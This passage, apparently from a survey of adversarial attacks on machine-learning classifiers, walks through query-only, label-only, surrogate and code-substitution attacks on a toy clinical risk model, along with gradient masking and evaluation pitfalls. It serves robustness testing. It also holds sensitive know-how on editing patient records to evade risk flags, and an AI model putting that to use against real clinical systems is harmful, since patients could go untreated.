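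Seo and Jeon (2025), in *FP-ZOO*, still describe the number of queries as a practical obstacle to using ZOO. Their version works on patches of the full-size image instead of a coarse grid. It succeeded on 97–100% of ImageNet images when any wrong class counted as success, but did worse when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong class. A yes/no clinical model has only one wrong class, so the two goals are the same.

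### When the software rounds the score

Many risk scores appear on screen as whole percentages. With h = 0.1, the toy patient's two risk scores for lactate round to 58% and 53%, so the estimated slope is 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. The two scores for creatinine round to 57% and 54%, for a slope of 0.15. The true slopes are 0.22 and 0.15, so the attacker still correctly ranks lactate above creatinine.

Because the software rounds risks to whole percentages, a smaller step makes the central difference less accurate here, although it would normally make it more accurate. With h = 0.01, the risk is 0.557 at the higher lactate value and 0.553 at the lower one, which round to 56% and 55%. The estimated slope is therefore 0.01 / 0.02 = 0.5. The creatinine readings also round to 56% and 55%, so the estimated slope for creatinine is 0.5 too, and the attacker can't rank the two inputs. For a patient whose risk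 was 0.552, all four readings would round to 55% and both slopes would appear to be zero.

Rounding can shift each predicted risk by up to half a percentage point, so the error in the slope can reach 0.01 / 2h, where h is the step. That is 0.05 for a step of 0.1 and 0.5 for a step of 0.01. ZOO used a step of 0.0001, for which the error could reach 50. At that step, the toy patient's risk changes by about 0.004 percentage points between the two lactate values, so both risks would usually round to the same percentage and almost every slope estimate would be zero.

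How much this matters depends on the attack. With h = 0.01, the toy patient's slopes still have the correct signs, so an attacker who moves every value by the full budget is unaffected. An attacker who wants to change only one value can no longer tell that lactate is the better choice. Lactate is better because it alone would have to fall by 0.244 to cross the threshold, while creatinine alone would have to fall by 0.367.

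Rounding the score is a weak defence because the attacker can take larger steps. In a neural network, however, the slope across a wide interval may differ from the slope at the patient's actual value. Yes/no fields are less of a problem for the attacker because they always change by a whole unit, which often changes the score enough to be visible after rounding.

### Changing all the inputs at once

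Instead of testing inputs one by one, an attacker can change all of them together in a random direction u, then in the opposite direction, and assign the difference in the output to every input in proportion to its part in the change. Averaging over n directions gives

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) × Σⱼ [f(x + σuⱼ) − f(x − σuⱼ)] uⱼ

where σ is the size of the step. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, drew each entry of u from a bell curve, a method known as natural evolution strategies (NES). Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), used an older method, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), in which each entry is +1 or −1 at random.

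Suppose the attacker's first direction raises both the toy patient's lactate and creatinine by 0.1. The central difference along it is 0.370, and the formula assigns this slope to both inputs. A second direction, which raises lactate and lowers creatinine, gives 0.074, so the estimate is 0.074 for lactate and −0.074 for creatinine. The creatinine estimate has the wrong sign. The average of the two estimates is 0.222 for lactate and 0.148 for creatinine, as before. The attack still takes four queries, so random directions save none on a record this short.

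They help with large inputs because n can be far smaller than d. Each estimate is then very noisy, but projected gradient descent uses only the signs, so it can make progress as long as enough of them are right. Errors also partly cancel over many steps. Ilyas and colleagues attacked a network with 268,203 inputs, trying to make it assign each image to a randomly chosen class. They succeeded for 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to compute one full central-difference gradient.

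The number of queries needed rose steeply as the model returned less information. When the attacker saw only the top class and its score, the median was 49,624 queries and the success rate was 93.6%. With only the top class's label, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate was 90%. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, the median attack would have cost about $22 with full scores and about $6,500 with labels alone.

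Uesato and colleagues compared the three gradient estimators on 100 ImageNet photographs, allowing up to 300 steps. With 256 estimates per step, the network's accuracy was 29% under SPSA, 30% under NES and 72% under ZOO. With 2,048 estimates, it fell to 2% under both SPSA and NES, and to 43% under ZOO. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO because they left out its shortcuts for large images. They thought the choice of estimator mattered relatively little, which seems right at least for NES and SPSA.

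On smaller images, SPSA brought accuracy below 5% after 2,048 queries. Researchers who want a thorough test often use far more. *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) used 100 steps with 2,000 samples per step, which requires at least 200,000 queries per image.

### Random search

An attacker can also try changes without estimating the gradient and keep any that help. The best-known attack of this kind is the Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed for images. It tries to reduce the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes, and succeeds once the gap is negative.

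The attack first adds vertical stripes to the image, raising or lowering each by the full budget ε. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each colour channel, randomly chooses whether to set all the square's pixels to the top or the bottom of their permitted range. The attack keeps the square if the gap shrinks and otherwise restores the previous image. Each attempt uses one query. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the default settings on an image of 224 × 224 pixels, they start 50 pixels wide and reach their final width of 3 pixels after 8,000 queries.

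With a limit of 10,000 queries and a maximum change of 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of the images that three ImageNet networks had classified correctly. Successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network, and a median of 1 to 24. On the network with a median of 1, the stripes alone were enough in at least half of the successful attacks.

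These numbers depend on the structure of images. Most image networks begin with filters that each look at a small square of neighbouring pixels, so a uniform square has a strong effect on them. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by changing the same number of pixels at scattered positions, each with its own random sign, and starting from random noise instead of stripes. The average rose from 73 queries to 393, and the median from 11 to 132. The order of columns in a patient record is arbitrary, so the larger numbers are probably a better guide to how random search performs there. Hourly measurements might be an exception, because adjacent hours form a natural block.

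The rest of the method applies easily to records. With ε = 0.2, the attack can set the toy patient's lactate to 0.6 or 1.0 and creatinine to 0.3 or 0.7. Suppose it starts at 0.6 and 0.7, where the risk is 0.540. Switching lactate to 1.0 raises the risk to 0.627, so the attack undoes that change. Switching creatinine to 0.3 lowers the risk to 0.480, which puts the patient below the threshold after three queries. Because each switch covers the full width of the permitted range, it changes the risk by several percentage points, and rounding does not hide the effect.

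A record with 30 numerical fields has more than a billion such combinations. For a logistic model, the attacker can find the best one within 31 queries by switching each field once and keeping the switches that help. Estimating one central-difference gradient takes about twice as many queries. In a neural network, the best value for one field can depend on the others, so the attacker may have to go through the fields several times.

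### Following the decision boundary

In a label-only attack, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to an input, because the label changes only at the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. Label-only attacks therefore start from an input that the model already puts in the wrong class, however different it is from the original, and gradually make it more like the original while keeping the wrong label.

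Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) called their version the Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack can start from random values or, for a patient record, from a real patient in the other class. Each iteration takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance from the original the same. If the label is still wrong, the attack takes a short step towards the original, and keeps that step if the label stays wrong. About half of the sideways steps should succeed if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do. It stops when it can no longer get closer to the original.

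On three ImageNet networks, the Boundary Attack produced smaller median changes than Carlini and Wagner's attack, but slightly larger ones than DeepFool, another gradient-based method. So an attacker who sees only the predicted labels doesn't necessarily have to make larger changes, provided they can make enough queries. Seo and Jeon say the Boundary Attack often needs hundreds of thousands of queries.

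Part of the waste is that the Boundary Attack learns nothing from rejected steps. Chen and colleagues used them to estimate a direction. Their attack, HopSkipJump, has three parts per iteration. Standing on the boundary at xₜ, it first tries B random directions of length δ and averages them:

v ≈ (1/B) × Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) u_b

Here φ is +1 if the model gives the wrong class and −1 if it gives the correct one, so v adds the directions that lead to an error and subtracts those that don't. With small δ and many samples, v points in the same direction as the gradient at the boundary. Next, the attack takes a step along v, halving the step length until the model's answer is wrong. Finally, it looks for the boundary on the straight line between this new point and the original input by repeatedly testing the midpoint.

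Suppose the attacker starts from a record identical to the toy patient's except for a creatinine of −0.5, which the model classifies as low risk. Midpoint tests find the boundary at a creatinine of 0.133, a change of 0.367 from the patient's record. From there, the attacker raises and lowers each value slightly. Lowering either value gives "low risk" and raising either gives "high risk", so v points equally towards lower lactate and lower creatinine. The attacker takes a step of 0.367 in that direction, then uses midpoint tests back towards the patient's record to reach a lactate of 0.706 and a creatinine of 0.274. The change is now 0.245, and the smallest possible change is 0.203. The whole process takes about 20 queries if the midpoint tests stop at a precision of 0.01.

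*Back in Black* (2021) reports that HopSkipJump outperformed the Boundary Attack with the same number of queries on handwritten digits, including against several defences. Later work reduces the number of queries needed for the midpoint tests. *ADBA* (2024) relies on the fact that an attacker can compare two directions without knowing exactly where either crosses the boundary. If a change of a given size causes an error in one direction but not in the other, two queries are enough to show which direction is better.

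Ilyas and colleagues used a different method in the attack that took the 2.7 million queries mentioned above. They added random noise to the altered image many times and used how often the desired class appeared as a substitute for the missing score. Each score therefore required many queries, and they needed multiple scores to estimate a gradient.

Label-only attacks have a practical advantage in a hospital because they find the boundary at the threshold the hospital actually uses, whether that is 50% or 10%, and so don't need the correction that an attack on the logit does. But a system that monitors its inputs might detect thousands of nearly identical records. Chen and colleagues mention such detection as a reason for attackers to use fewer queries.

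### Label-only attacks on tables

The midpoint between a smoker and a non-smoker is not a valid record, so HopSkipJump needs changes before it can handle yes/no fields or categories. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes a label-only attack designed for tables that mix numbers and categories. The attack first ranks the fields by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each field contributed to a prediction. It then makes larger and larger random changes, mostly to the highest-ranked fields, until the predicted class changes. It locates the boundary with midpoint tests, then moves fields back towards their original values one step at a time, keeping each step that leaves the predicted class wrong.

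The experiments used eight models and five data sets. In all 40 combinations, the attack made the model predict a chosen class in 95.37% to 100% of attempts. Logistic regression, tree-based models and neural networks were about equally vulnerable. The data sets covered credit card approval, forest types, survival on the *Titanic*, a balance scale and tic-tac-toe, so none was clinical.

The attack took an average of 3.27 to 10 iterations, with 10 as the maximum. Kazoom and colleagues treat this as evidence that it needs few queries, but one iteration can take many queries. By their analysis, the final stage alone can take K queries for each of d fields, where K is the largest number of updates per field. With 30 fields and K = 10, that is 300 queries, in addition to those used to search for the boundary. Calculating SHAP values also takes queries, because it compares the model's outputs with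 and without each field, in many combinations of the others. An attacker who reads the values off an explanation screen avoids these queries, but has more than label-only access.

The evidence that the altered records are valid is also weak. After each change, the attack moves values back into their permitted ranges, restores whole numbers and applies any rules the user supplies. Kazoom and colleagues say that this guarantees validity, but that depends on how complete the rules are, and they didn't measure how many altered records were plausible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, if X always moves first, replacing a single X with an O produces a board that no legal game can reach, even though every square still contains a permitted symbol.

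In the balance scale data, the weights and distances in each record determine the true label. Moving a weight can change which way the scale tips, and when it does, the model's new answer is correct and the "successful" attack has found no error. For these reasons, the success rates above 95% are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could fool a clinical model with valid records.

### Training a surrogate

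In a transfer attack, the attacker does most of the computation on a surrogate model, whose gradients they can compute. An attacker who has suitable patient data with known outcomes can train the surrogate without querying the target. Otherwise, they have to query the target and use its predictions as labels.

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues described how to do this with little data in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The attacker collects a small set of inputs, asks the target to label them and trains a first surrogate. For each input x, the attacker then creates a new one:

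x_new = x + λ · sign(∇F(x))

Here F is the surrogate's score for the class the target returned, and λ is the step size. The new inputs lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, so the attacker learns more about the boundary from their labels than from labels for random inputs. The target labels the new inputs, the attacker retrains the surrogate on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats.

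Each round doubles the data, so n initial inputs and ρ rounds require n · 2^ρ queries. Starting with 150 inputs, five rounds take 4,800 queries. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reduces this by doubling for only σ rounds and adding a fixed number κ of new inputs in each later round, for a total of n · 2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With σ = 2 and κ = 300, the same five rounds take 1,500. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, a surrogate for a handwritten-digit classifier took many more queries, 64,000, and reached about 96% accuracy.

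The attacker builds the surrogate once and can then use it on any number of patients. For a 30-field record, estimating a single central-difference gradient for each of 1,000 patients would take 60,000 queries. The surrogate would take 4,800, plus one query per patient to check the result. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that only the surrogate needs to have gradients, and that the method has worked against decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

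The surrogate's boundary never quite matches the target's, so a change that works on the surrogate may fail on the target. Suppose a surrogate for the toy model has learned weights of 0.7 for both lactate and creatinine, with the correct weight for age and the correct intercept. The smallest change that crosses the surrogate's threshold lowers both values by 0.079. After that change, the risk on the real model is still 0.525, and the patient keeps the high-risk flag. Lowering both values by the full 0.2 removes the flag on both models. Attackers therefore usually push the record well past the surrogate's threshold, which requires larger changes than attacking the target directly.

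In *ZOO*'s experiments, transfer attacks fooled the target on at most 40.6% of handwritten digits and 76.1% of small colour photographs, while direct queries succeeded on all of them. Transfer did worse although the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, which an attacker can't normally arrange. Transfer can also fail for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Uesato and colleagues tested a defence that cleans up images before classifying them. Its accuracy was 75% when the attack came from a copy of the network without the cleaning step, and 0% when they computed gradients through the whole system.

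### Substituting diagnosis codes

For records made of codes, the attacker can score each possible edit by making it and querying the model, but there are many edits to score. In the heart failure insurance data described earlier, a patient's table has about 337,000 cells, so trying every addition and deletion would take more queries than estimating a full gradient for an image. Attacks on such records therefore need a short list of candidate edits, and clinical plausibility is a natural way to choose them.

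*SurvAttack* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2024) uses medical classification systems to limit which codes it considers. Diagnosis codes (ICD-9) and drug codes (ATC) form trees, with related codes under a common parent. For each code in the record, the attack considers only its siblings. Some siblings contradict each other, such as type 1 and type 2 diabetes or an open and a closed fracture of the same bone, so the attack keeps a sibling only if it appears in at least 75% of the cases where the original code does.

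This filter suits additions better than replacements. A sibling code that usually appears with the original will look natural when added next to it. But two drugs that doctors prescribe as alternatives rarely appear together, so the filter rejects what might be the most believable replacements.

SurvAttack scores every deletion and every permitted addition as

h = ΔF × e^(λ·SI)

where ΔF is the change in the model's prediction and SI is the similarity between the original and altered records. A separate neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, and SI measures how closely the two lists align, with 1 as the maximum. The attack makes the highest-scoring edits first and tries replacements as it goes. It stops when the prediction reaches the desired value or when similarity would fall below 0.90.

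The targets were survival models, which predict how long a patient will remain free of some event. The data covered 77,809 hospital patients, with an average of 66 codes each over five visits, and the event was acute kidney injury. For 84% of the patients, the records ended without one, so the data show only that they avoided it up to that date. The usual measure for such models is the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that the model ranks in the right order. Random ranking scores about 0.5. These were the results for 3,549 patients when the attack could alter every record:

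| Model | No attack | Random edits | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.711 | 0.641 | 0.084 |
| DeepSurv | 0.693 | 0.564 | 0.057 |
| N-MTLR | 0.624 | 0.475 | 0.059 |
| DeepHit | 0.653 | 0.332 | 0.069 |

A c-index of 0.057 means that the model ranked almost every pair backwards. SurvAttack only queries the model, but it requires a lot of knowledge about the patients. To reverse the ranking, it uses each patient's true outcome to decide whether to raise or lower the prediction, and by how much. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues suggest that an attacker might know who is urgent from an earlier medical assessment, but that is much less than knowing who will develop kidney injury and when. The attacker also needs patient data to calculate how often codes occur together and to train the similarity network.

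Much of the damage to DeepSurv and CoxCC came from reversing how they ranked patients with a recorded kidney injury relative to those without. Among the 565 patients with a recorded injury, DeepSurv's c-index fell only from 0.550 to 0.413 and CoxCC's from 0.549 to 0.455. DeepHit's c-index fell much further in this group, from 0.653 to 0.064.

An attack took about 18 seconds per patient. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but testing each deletion alone would take about 66 for the average patient, and each permitted sibling would add one more. The total is probably in the hundreds, far fewer than a search over all codes would need.

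In one example, the attack lowered a patient's predicted survival time from 6.03 to 4.32, when the true value was 6.86. It made 11 edits to a record of 44 codes: two deletions, four replacements and five additions. The two versions had a similarity score of 0.96, although a clinician comparing them would find one edit for every four codes in the original. One replacement swapped a sedative for another from the same group, which few people would question.

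Other edits are harder to accept as small. The diagnosis that SurvAttack added most often was acute myocardial infarction (heart attack), in 12.4% of attacks. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite evidence that a heart attack raises the risk of acute kidney injury 2.6-fold, so a model should predict an earlier kidney injury when this diagnosis is added. The error is in the record, and preventing it mainly requires checking who can add diagnoses.

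## Why gradient access usually wins, and when it fails

An attacker who has a model's parameters can also run the model on any record and see its prediction, so they can carry out every query-only attack as well as the attacks that need gradients. The best white-box attack on a model is therefore never weaker than the best query-only attack with the same perturbation budget and the same rules for valid records. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call the black-box setting "a strict subset" of the white-box one.

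Gradient access can't weaken the best possible attack, but a particular gradient-based algorithm can still do worse than a query-only one. With a budget of 0.2, projected gradient descent (PGD) failed on the toy patient when it took 100 steps of 0.001, while random search succeeded after three queries. An attacker with the parameters could have taken larger steps or run the same random search. A tester who compared only those two runs would have wrongly concluded that gradients are a disadvantage.

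Gradient access may also lose its advantage when the attacker doesn't have the whole system. Hospital software may round values or fill in missing ones before passing them to the model. An attacker who has the weights but doesn't know about these steps computes gradients for a slightly different system, so someone who queries the real one may do better.

### Aligned and random changes

Containment shows that having the parameters can't hurt, but not how much it helps. Suppose a logistic model has d inputs, all with the same weight w, and the attacker can move each input by ε. If every input moves in the direction that lowers the logit, the logit falls by εwd. If the attacker chooses each direction by tossing a coin, most of the moves cancel out. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is εw√d. The aligned change is therefore √d times as large as a typical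 random one:

| Input | Changeable values (d) | Advantage of the aligned change (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| Toy patient | 2 | 1.4 |
| Record with 30 fields | 30 | 5.5 |
| Intensive-care record | 912 | 30 |
| Colour image of 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388 |

In the intensive-care record, every value has a weight of 0.02 and the budget is 0.2. A patient with a logit of 2 has a risk of 88%. The aligned change lowers the logit by 3.65, which reduces the risk to 16%. A random change typically moves the logit by only 0.12. Reaching the threshold would take a change more than 16 standard deviations from the average, so guessing would essentially never work. On the toy patient, a random guess has a one in four chance of working.

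Real weights are unequal, which reduces the advantage of gradient access. In general, this advantage is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. If three of a record's 30 fields carry nearly all the weight in equal shares, the advantage is about √3, or 1.7, instead of the 5.5 it would be if all 30 weights were equal. Many clinical scores depend heavily on a few strong predictors, so gradients probably help less in attacks on these scores than in attacks on images.

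Goodfellow and colleagues found indirect evidence that random changes have little in common with changes aligned with the gradient. They trained a network on images of digits, randomly adding or subtracting the full budget at each pixel, and then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. The network misclassified 86.2% of the attacked images, compared with 89.4% after training without noise and 17.9% after training on gradient-aligned changes.

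Query-only attacks use their queries to find which directions align with the gradient, rather than guessing. An attacker with the model's parameters gets the same information from one backward pass.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) extended this reasoning to neural networks. If the loss is nearly linear near the original input, the best attack raises it by about ε times the size of the gradient. When the budget limits each input separately, that size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For the toy patient's lactate and creatinine, the sum is 0.668, so an attack with a budget of 0.2 should raise the loss by about 0.134. The actual rise is 0.145.

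They also corrected Goodfellow and colleagues' prediction that the damage grows in proportion to the number of inputs, d. Developers usually scale the initial weights by 1/√d to keep the signals inside the network at a steady size. With such weights, the effect of an aligned change grows only as √d, and the effect of a random change doesn't grow at all.

To test whether larger inputs make networks easier to fool, researchers enlarged small photographs from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a network for each size. All the networks were about equally accurate on unaltered images. The gradients grew in proportion to the square root of the number of pixels, and the networks with larger inputs were easier to fool, although copying pixels adds no information. Strong adversarial training weakened and eventually removed this effect, but it also reduced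 accuracy somewhat. In a separate comparison of networks trained by different methods, the average size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly.

An intensive-care record that repeats each blood result every hour until the next test is similarly redundant. But an attacker who can edit only the original result gains less from the copies, because they all change with it.

However, a small gradient does not always mean that a model is robust. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues assume in their analysis that gradients are informative, but gradients are sometimes zero, noisy or misleading even when nearby inputs fool the model. This is called gradient masking, and it has several causes.

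### When the model is too confident

The simplest cause of failure is saturation. For a patient who deteriorates (y = 1), the factor p − y in a logistic model's gradient shrinks towards zero as the predicted risk p approaches 1.

In exact arithmetic, p − y, the predicted risk minus the label, would never reach zero, and the fast gradient sign method and PGD need only the sign of the gradient. But most neural networks use 32-bit numbers, which are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart just below 1. At a logit of 18, the predicted risk before rounding is about 1 − 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is closer to 1 than to the next 32-bit number below 1, so the software stores 1. If the label is also 1, p − y is exactly zero, and so is every entry of the gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves the record unchanged.

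A model can reach this state without becoming harder to fool. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant changes none of its decisions. Multiplying the toy model's weights and intercept by 82 raises the toy patient's logit from 0.22 to 18.04 but leaves the 50% threshold in the same place. Lowering lactate by just over 0.244 still removes the high-risk flag, but PGD from the original record now fails at every budget.

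Label-only attacks work as before on this model, because no label has changed. Random search also succeeds, since its large changes to the inputs cross the threshold. But a score-based attack that estimates slopes can fail if the software rounds its output. Raising or lowering lactate by 0.1 gives a risk of 100% either way, so the estimated slope is zero.

The confidence at which the gradient disappears depends on the number format. With 16-bit numbers, which some developers use to save time and memory, the risk rounds to 1 at a logit of about 8 (99.97%). With 64-bit numbers, the logit has to reach about 37.

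The range of logits over which the gradient is usable also depends on the patient's outcome. If the patient does not deteriorate, y = 0 and the factor is p, which 32-bit numbers can represent accurately down to about 10⁻³⁸. The gradient therefore remains usable down to a logit of about −87 for a low-risk patient, but only up to about 17 for a high-risk one. A tester could wrongly conclude that the model never misses a sick patient but often raises false alarms about healthy ones.

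A risk score for deterioration should almost never be confident enough to saturate. Saturation is more likely in a network that detects obvious findings on images or overfits its training data. The amount of training data also matters, as a later section explains.

### Zero gradients on ballots

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. Like many diagnoses, this is a yes/no question whose answer is usually obvious. None of the classifiers had any defence against attacks.

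The researchers ran PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. The gradient at the first step was exactly zero for all 1,000 images on ResNet-20, a common type of image network, trained only on clear cases. On a small network with three convolutional layers, it was zero for all the marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. It was never zero on a linear model.

These networks have a separate output for each class, so a gap of 18 between the logits isn't enough to remove the gradient. The software stores the wrong class's small probability separately, and the gradient vanishes only when that probability also becomes zero. For one ambiguous mark, ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6. The wrong class should have had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the calculation returned zero. A similar mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1, which gave the wrong class a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and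 the gradient was still usable.

Mahmood and colleagues then attacked the networks with Auto-PGD, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the gap between the two logits. They adapted the second loss from the one by Croce and Hein that needs a third logit, by leaving out the denominator. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the gradient of the logit gap doesn't shrink when the model is confident. These were ResNet-20's robust accuracies:

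| Budget per pixel | Clear training cases, cross-entropy | Clear training cases, logit gap | Ambiguous marks added, cross-entropy | Ambiguous marks added, logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace the image with any other, so no classifier can be robust to it. The 100% in the last row must therefore come from a failed attack. At 16/255, however, the network trained on clear cases resisted the attack that used the better loss, while the one trained with ambiguous marks failed completely. A zero gradient does not show whether a model is robust.

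The two losses gave almost identical results for the linear model and one of the two transformers, as the arithmetic implies for a two-class model that is not saturated.

### Changing the loss

Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, reported zero gradients in ordinary image networks before Mahmood and colleagues, who thought they were the first to see them in classifiers without defences. Many of the images on which Lee and Chandrakasan's attacks failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. In one small network, a black-box attack did better than a white-box one.

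They tried two remedies. One divides the logits by a constant before computing the loss, which undoes the scaling in the toy model. The other lowers the loss for the second most likely class instead of raising the loss for the correct one. In a yes/no model, this means switching the label. For the rescaled toy patient, the factor p − 1, which rounds to 0, becomes p − 0, which rounds to 1, so the attack can use the full weights again. Switching the label generally worked better in their white-box tests. For one small network, it reduced robust accuracy from 6.26% to 0.10% under PGD and from 28.66% to 9.93% under the fast gradient sign method.

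The errors were large enough to distort comparisons between models. In one test, robust accuracy seemed 10.14 percentage points higher for a network 16 times as wide as another. Correcting the attack for tiny losses and for abrupt changes in slope inside the network reduced the difference to 0.41 points. A hospital that compared two models with an uncorrected attack might choose the more confident one, believing it was safer.

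No single fixed divisor suits every patient. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead divide the logits by the current gap between the top two, then multiply by a factor chosen to minimise rounding errors. With a factor of 1, as in an earlier version, the toy patient's gap becomes 1 and the risk used in the attack becomes 73%, whatever the original scale. On three standard image datasets, their loss produced stronger attacks than cross-entropy, the logit gap or the earlier version.

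A yes/no model probably doesn't need such refinements. If the attack uses only the signs of the gradient and the software can compute the logit accurately, attacking the logit directly gives the right direction.

### Tree ensembles

Changing the loss doesn't help when the model has no useful gradient. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether lactate is above 0.65, and gives the same output to all patients in the same group. A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many trees, so its score is flat almost everywhere and jumps where an input crosses one of the thresholds.

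Suppose the only lactate threshold near the toy patient's value of 0.8 is 0.65. An attacker who estimates the slope by querying lactate values of 0.9 and 0.7 gets the same score both times, so the estimate is zero, even though lowering lactate by 0.16 would cross the threshold.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how much this can mislead a tester. They attacked two kinds of tree ensemble: random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost models, which add up many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The four data sets came from cybersecurity, not medicine, but they are tables of standardised values like those in many clinical models. The main measure was accuracy under attack, averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. For XGBoost, the results were:

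| Data | No attack | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| Network intrusions | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| Encrypted traffic | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

A tester who used only ZOO, the attack based on finite differences, on the phishing data would have concluded that XGBoost was almost perfectly robust. But the Square Attack, which makes large random changes and keeps those that help, reduced average accuracy to 0.362. The difference between the two attacks was similar when the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, averaging 0.53 to 0.58 across the data sets.

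The difference in query counts doesn't explain ZOO's failure. For the 48 phishing fields, ZOO made 980 queries at each budget, compared with 150 for the Square Attack, and giving it up to ten times as many steps made no difference on these data. These extra tests didn't change the distance between the two values in each comparison. A wider interval would cross more thresholds, so it might have made ZOO work, much as it helps an attacker cope with rounded scores.

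HopSkipJump uses only labels, so flat regions don't cause it the same problem. It was still much weaker than the Square Attack on three of the four data sets, probably because it had too few queries to estimate a direction in 40 or more dimensions. On the ten-field data from connected devices, the two attacks were similarly strong.

Random forests gave ZOO slightly more usable signal, since averaging many trees makes the output change in more and smaller jumps. On phishing data, average accuracy was 0.915 under ZOO and 0.793 under the Square Attack. On network intrusion data, it was 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under the Square Attack, so the ZOO results badly overestimated robustness there too.

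None of the attacks had to produce valid records. Most of the phishing fields have only two or three possible values, and a shift of up to 0.30 standard deviations usually gives a value in between. The low accuracies therefore don't measure how easily someone could fool these models with real websites, but they show that the choice of attack can matter more than the choice of model.

The containment argument also holds for tree ensembles, although gradients aren't involved. Someone who has the ensemble can read every threshold and calculate how far each input must move to cross it, while a query-only attacker has to find the thresholds by trial and error.

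### Rounded and binned inputs

A model can be smooth and still have no useful gradient if the software rounds its inputs first. Many bedside scores similarly give the same number of points to every age or heart rate within a range.

Suppose the hospital's software rounds lactate to the nearest 0.5 before applying the toy model. The toy patient's 0.8 becomes 1.0, for a logit of 0.4 and a risk of 60%. A tiny change in lactate has no effect on the risk, so the gradient with respect to lactate is zero. But once lactate falls below 0.75, it rounds to 0.5, the logit drops to −0.05 and the patient loses the high-risk flag. An attacker who changes only lactate has to lower it by just over 0.05, compared with 0.244 without rounding, so rounding makes the attack easier for this patient even though it hides the gradient.

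Athalye and colleagues attack such systems by using the real rounding on the forward pass, so the predictions are correct. On the backward pass, they replace the rounding with a similar smooth function, such as one that returns its input unchanged. For the toy patient, the gradient for lactate is then (0.60 − 1) × 0.9 = −0.36, which correctly indicates that lowering lactate raises the loss. This method, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, often needs more steps because its gradients are slightly wrong.

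"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" tests gradient attacks on thermometer encoding, a defence that converts each brightness value into a list of yes/no answers: above 0.1, above 0.2 and so on. A value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A network with this encoding kept 50% accuracy on small photographs under an attack that the defence's developers had designed for such lists, which could change each brightness value by up to 0.031. An attack that replaced each yes/no answer with a smooth ramp, only when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 1% at about half that limit and 0% at the full limit.

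The developers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced it to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gives without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues think training against a weak attack left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

Randomness can also make gradients unreliable. Some networks switch off units at random for each prediction, and some hospital software might fill in missing values with random draws, so a single gradient reflects only one draw. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that switches off units at random by averaging ten gradients at each step, which reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031. The defence's developers had tested it with a single gradient step.

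### Steps that are too small

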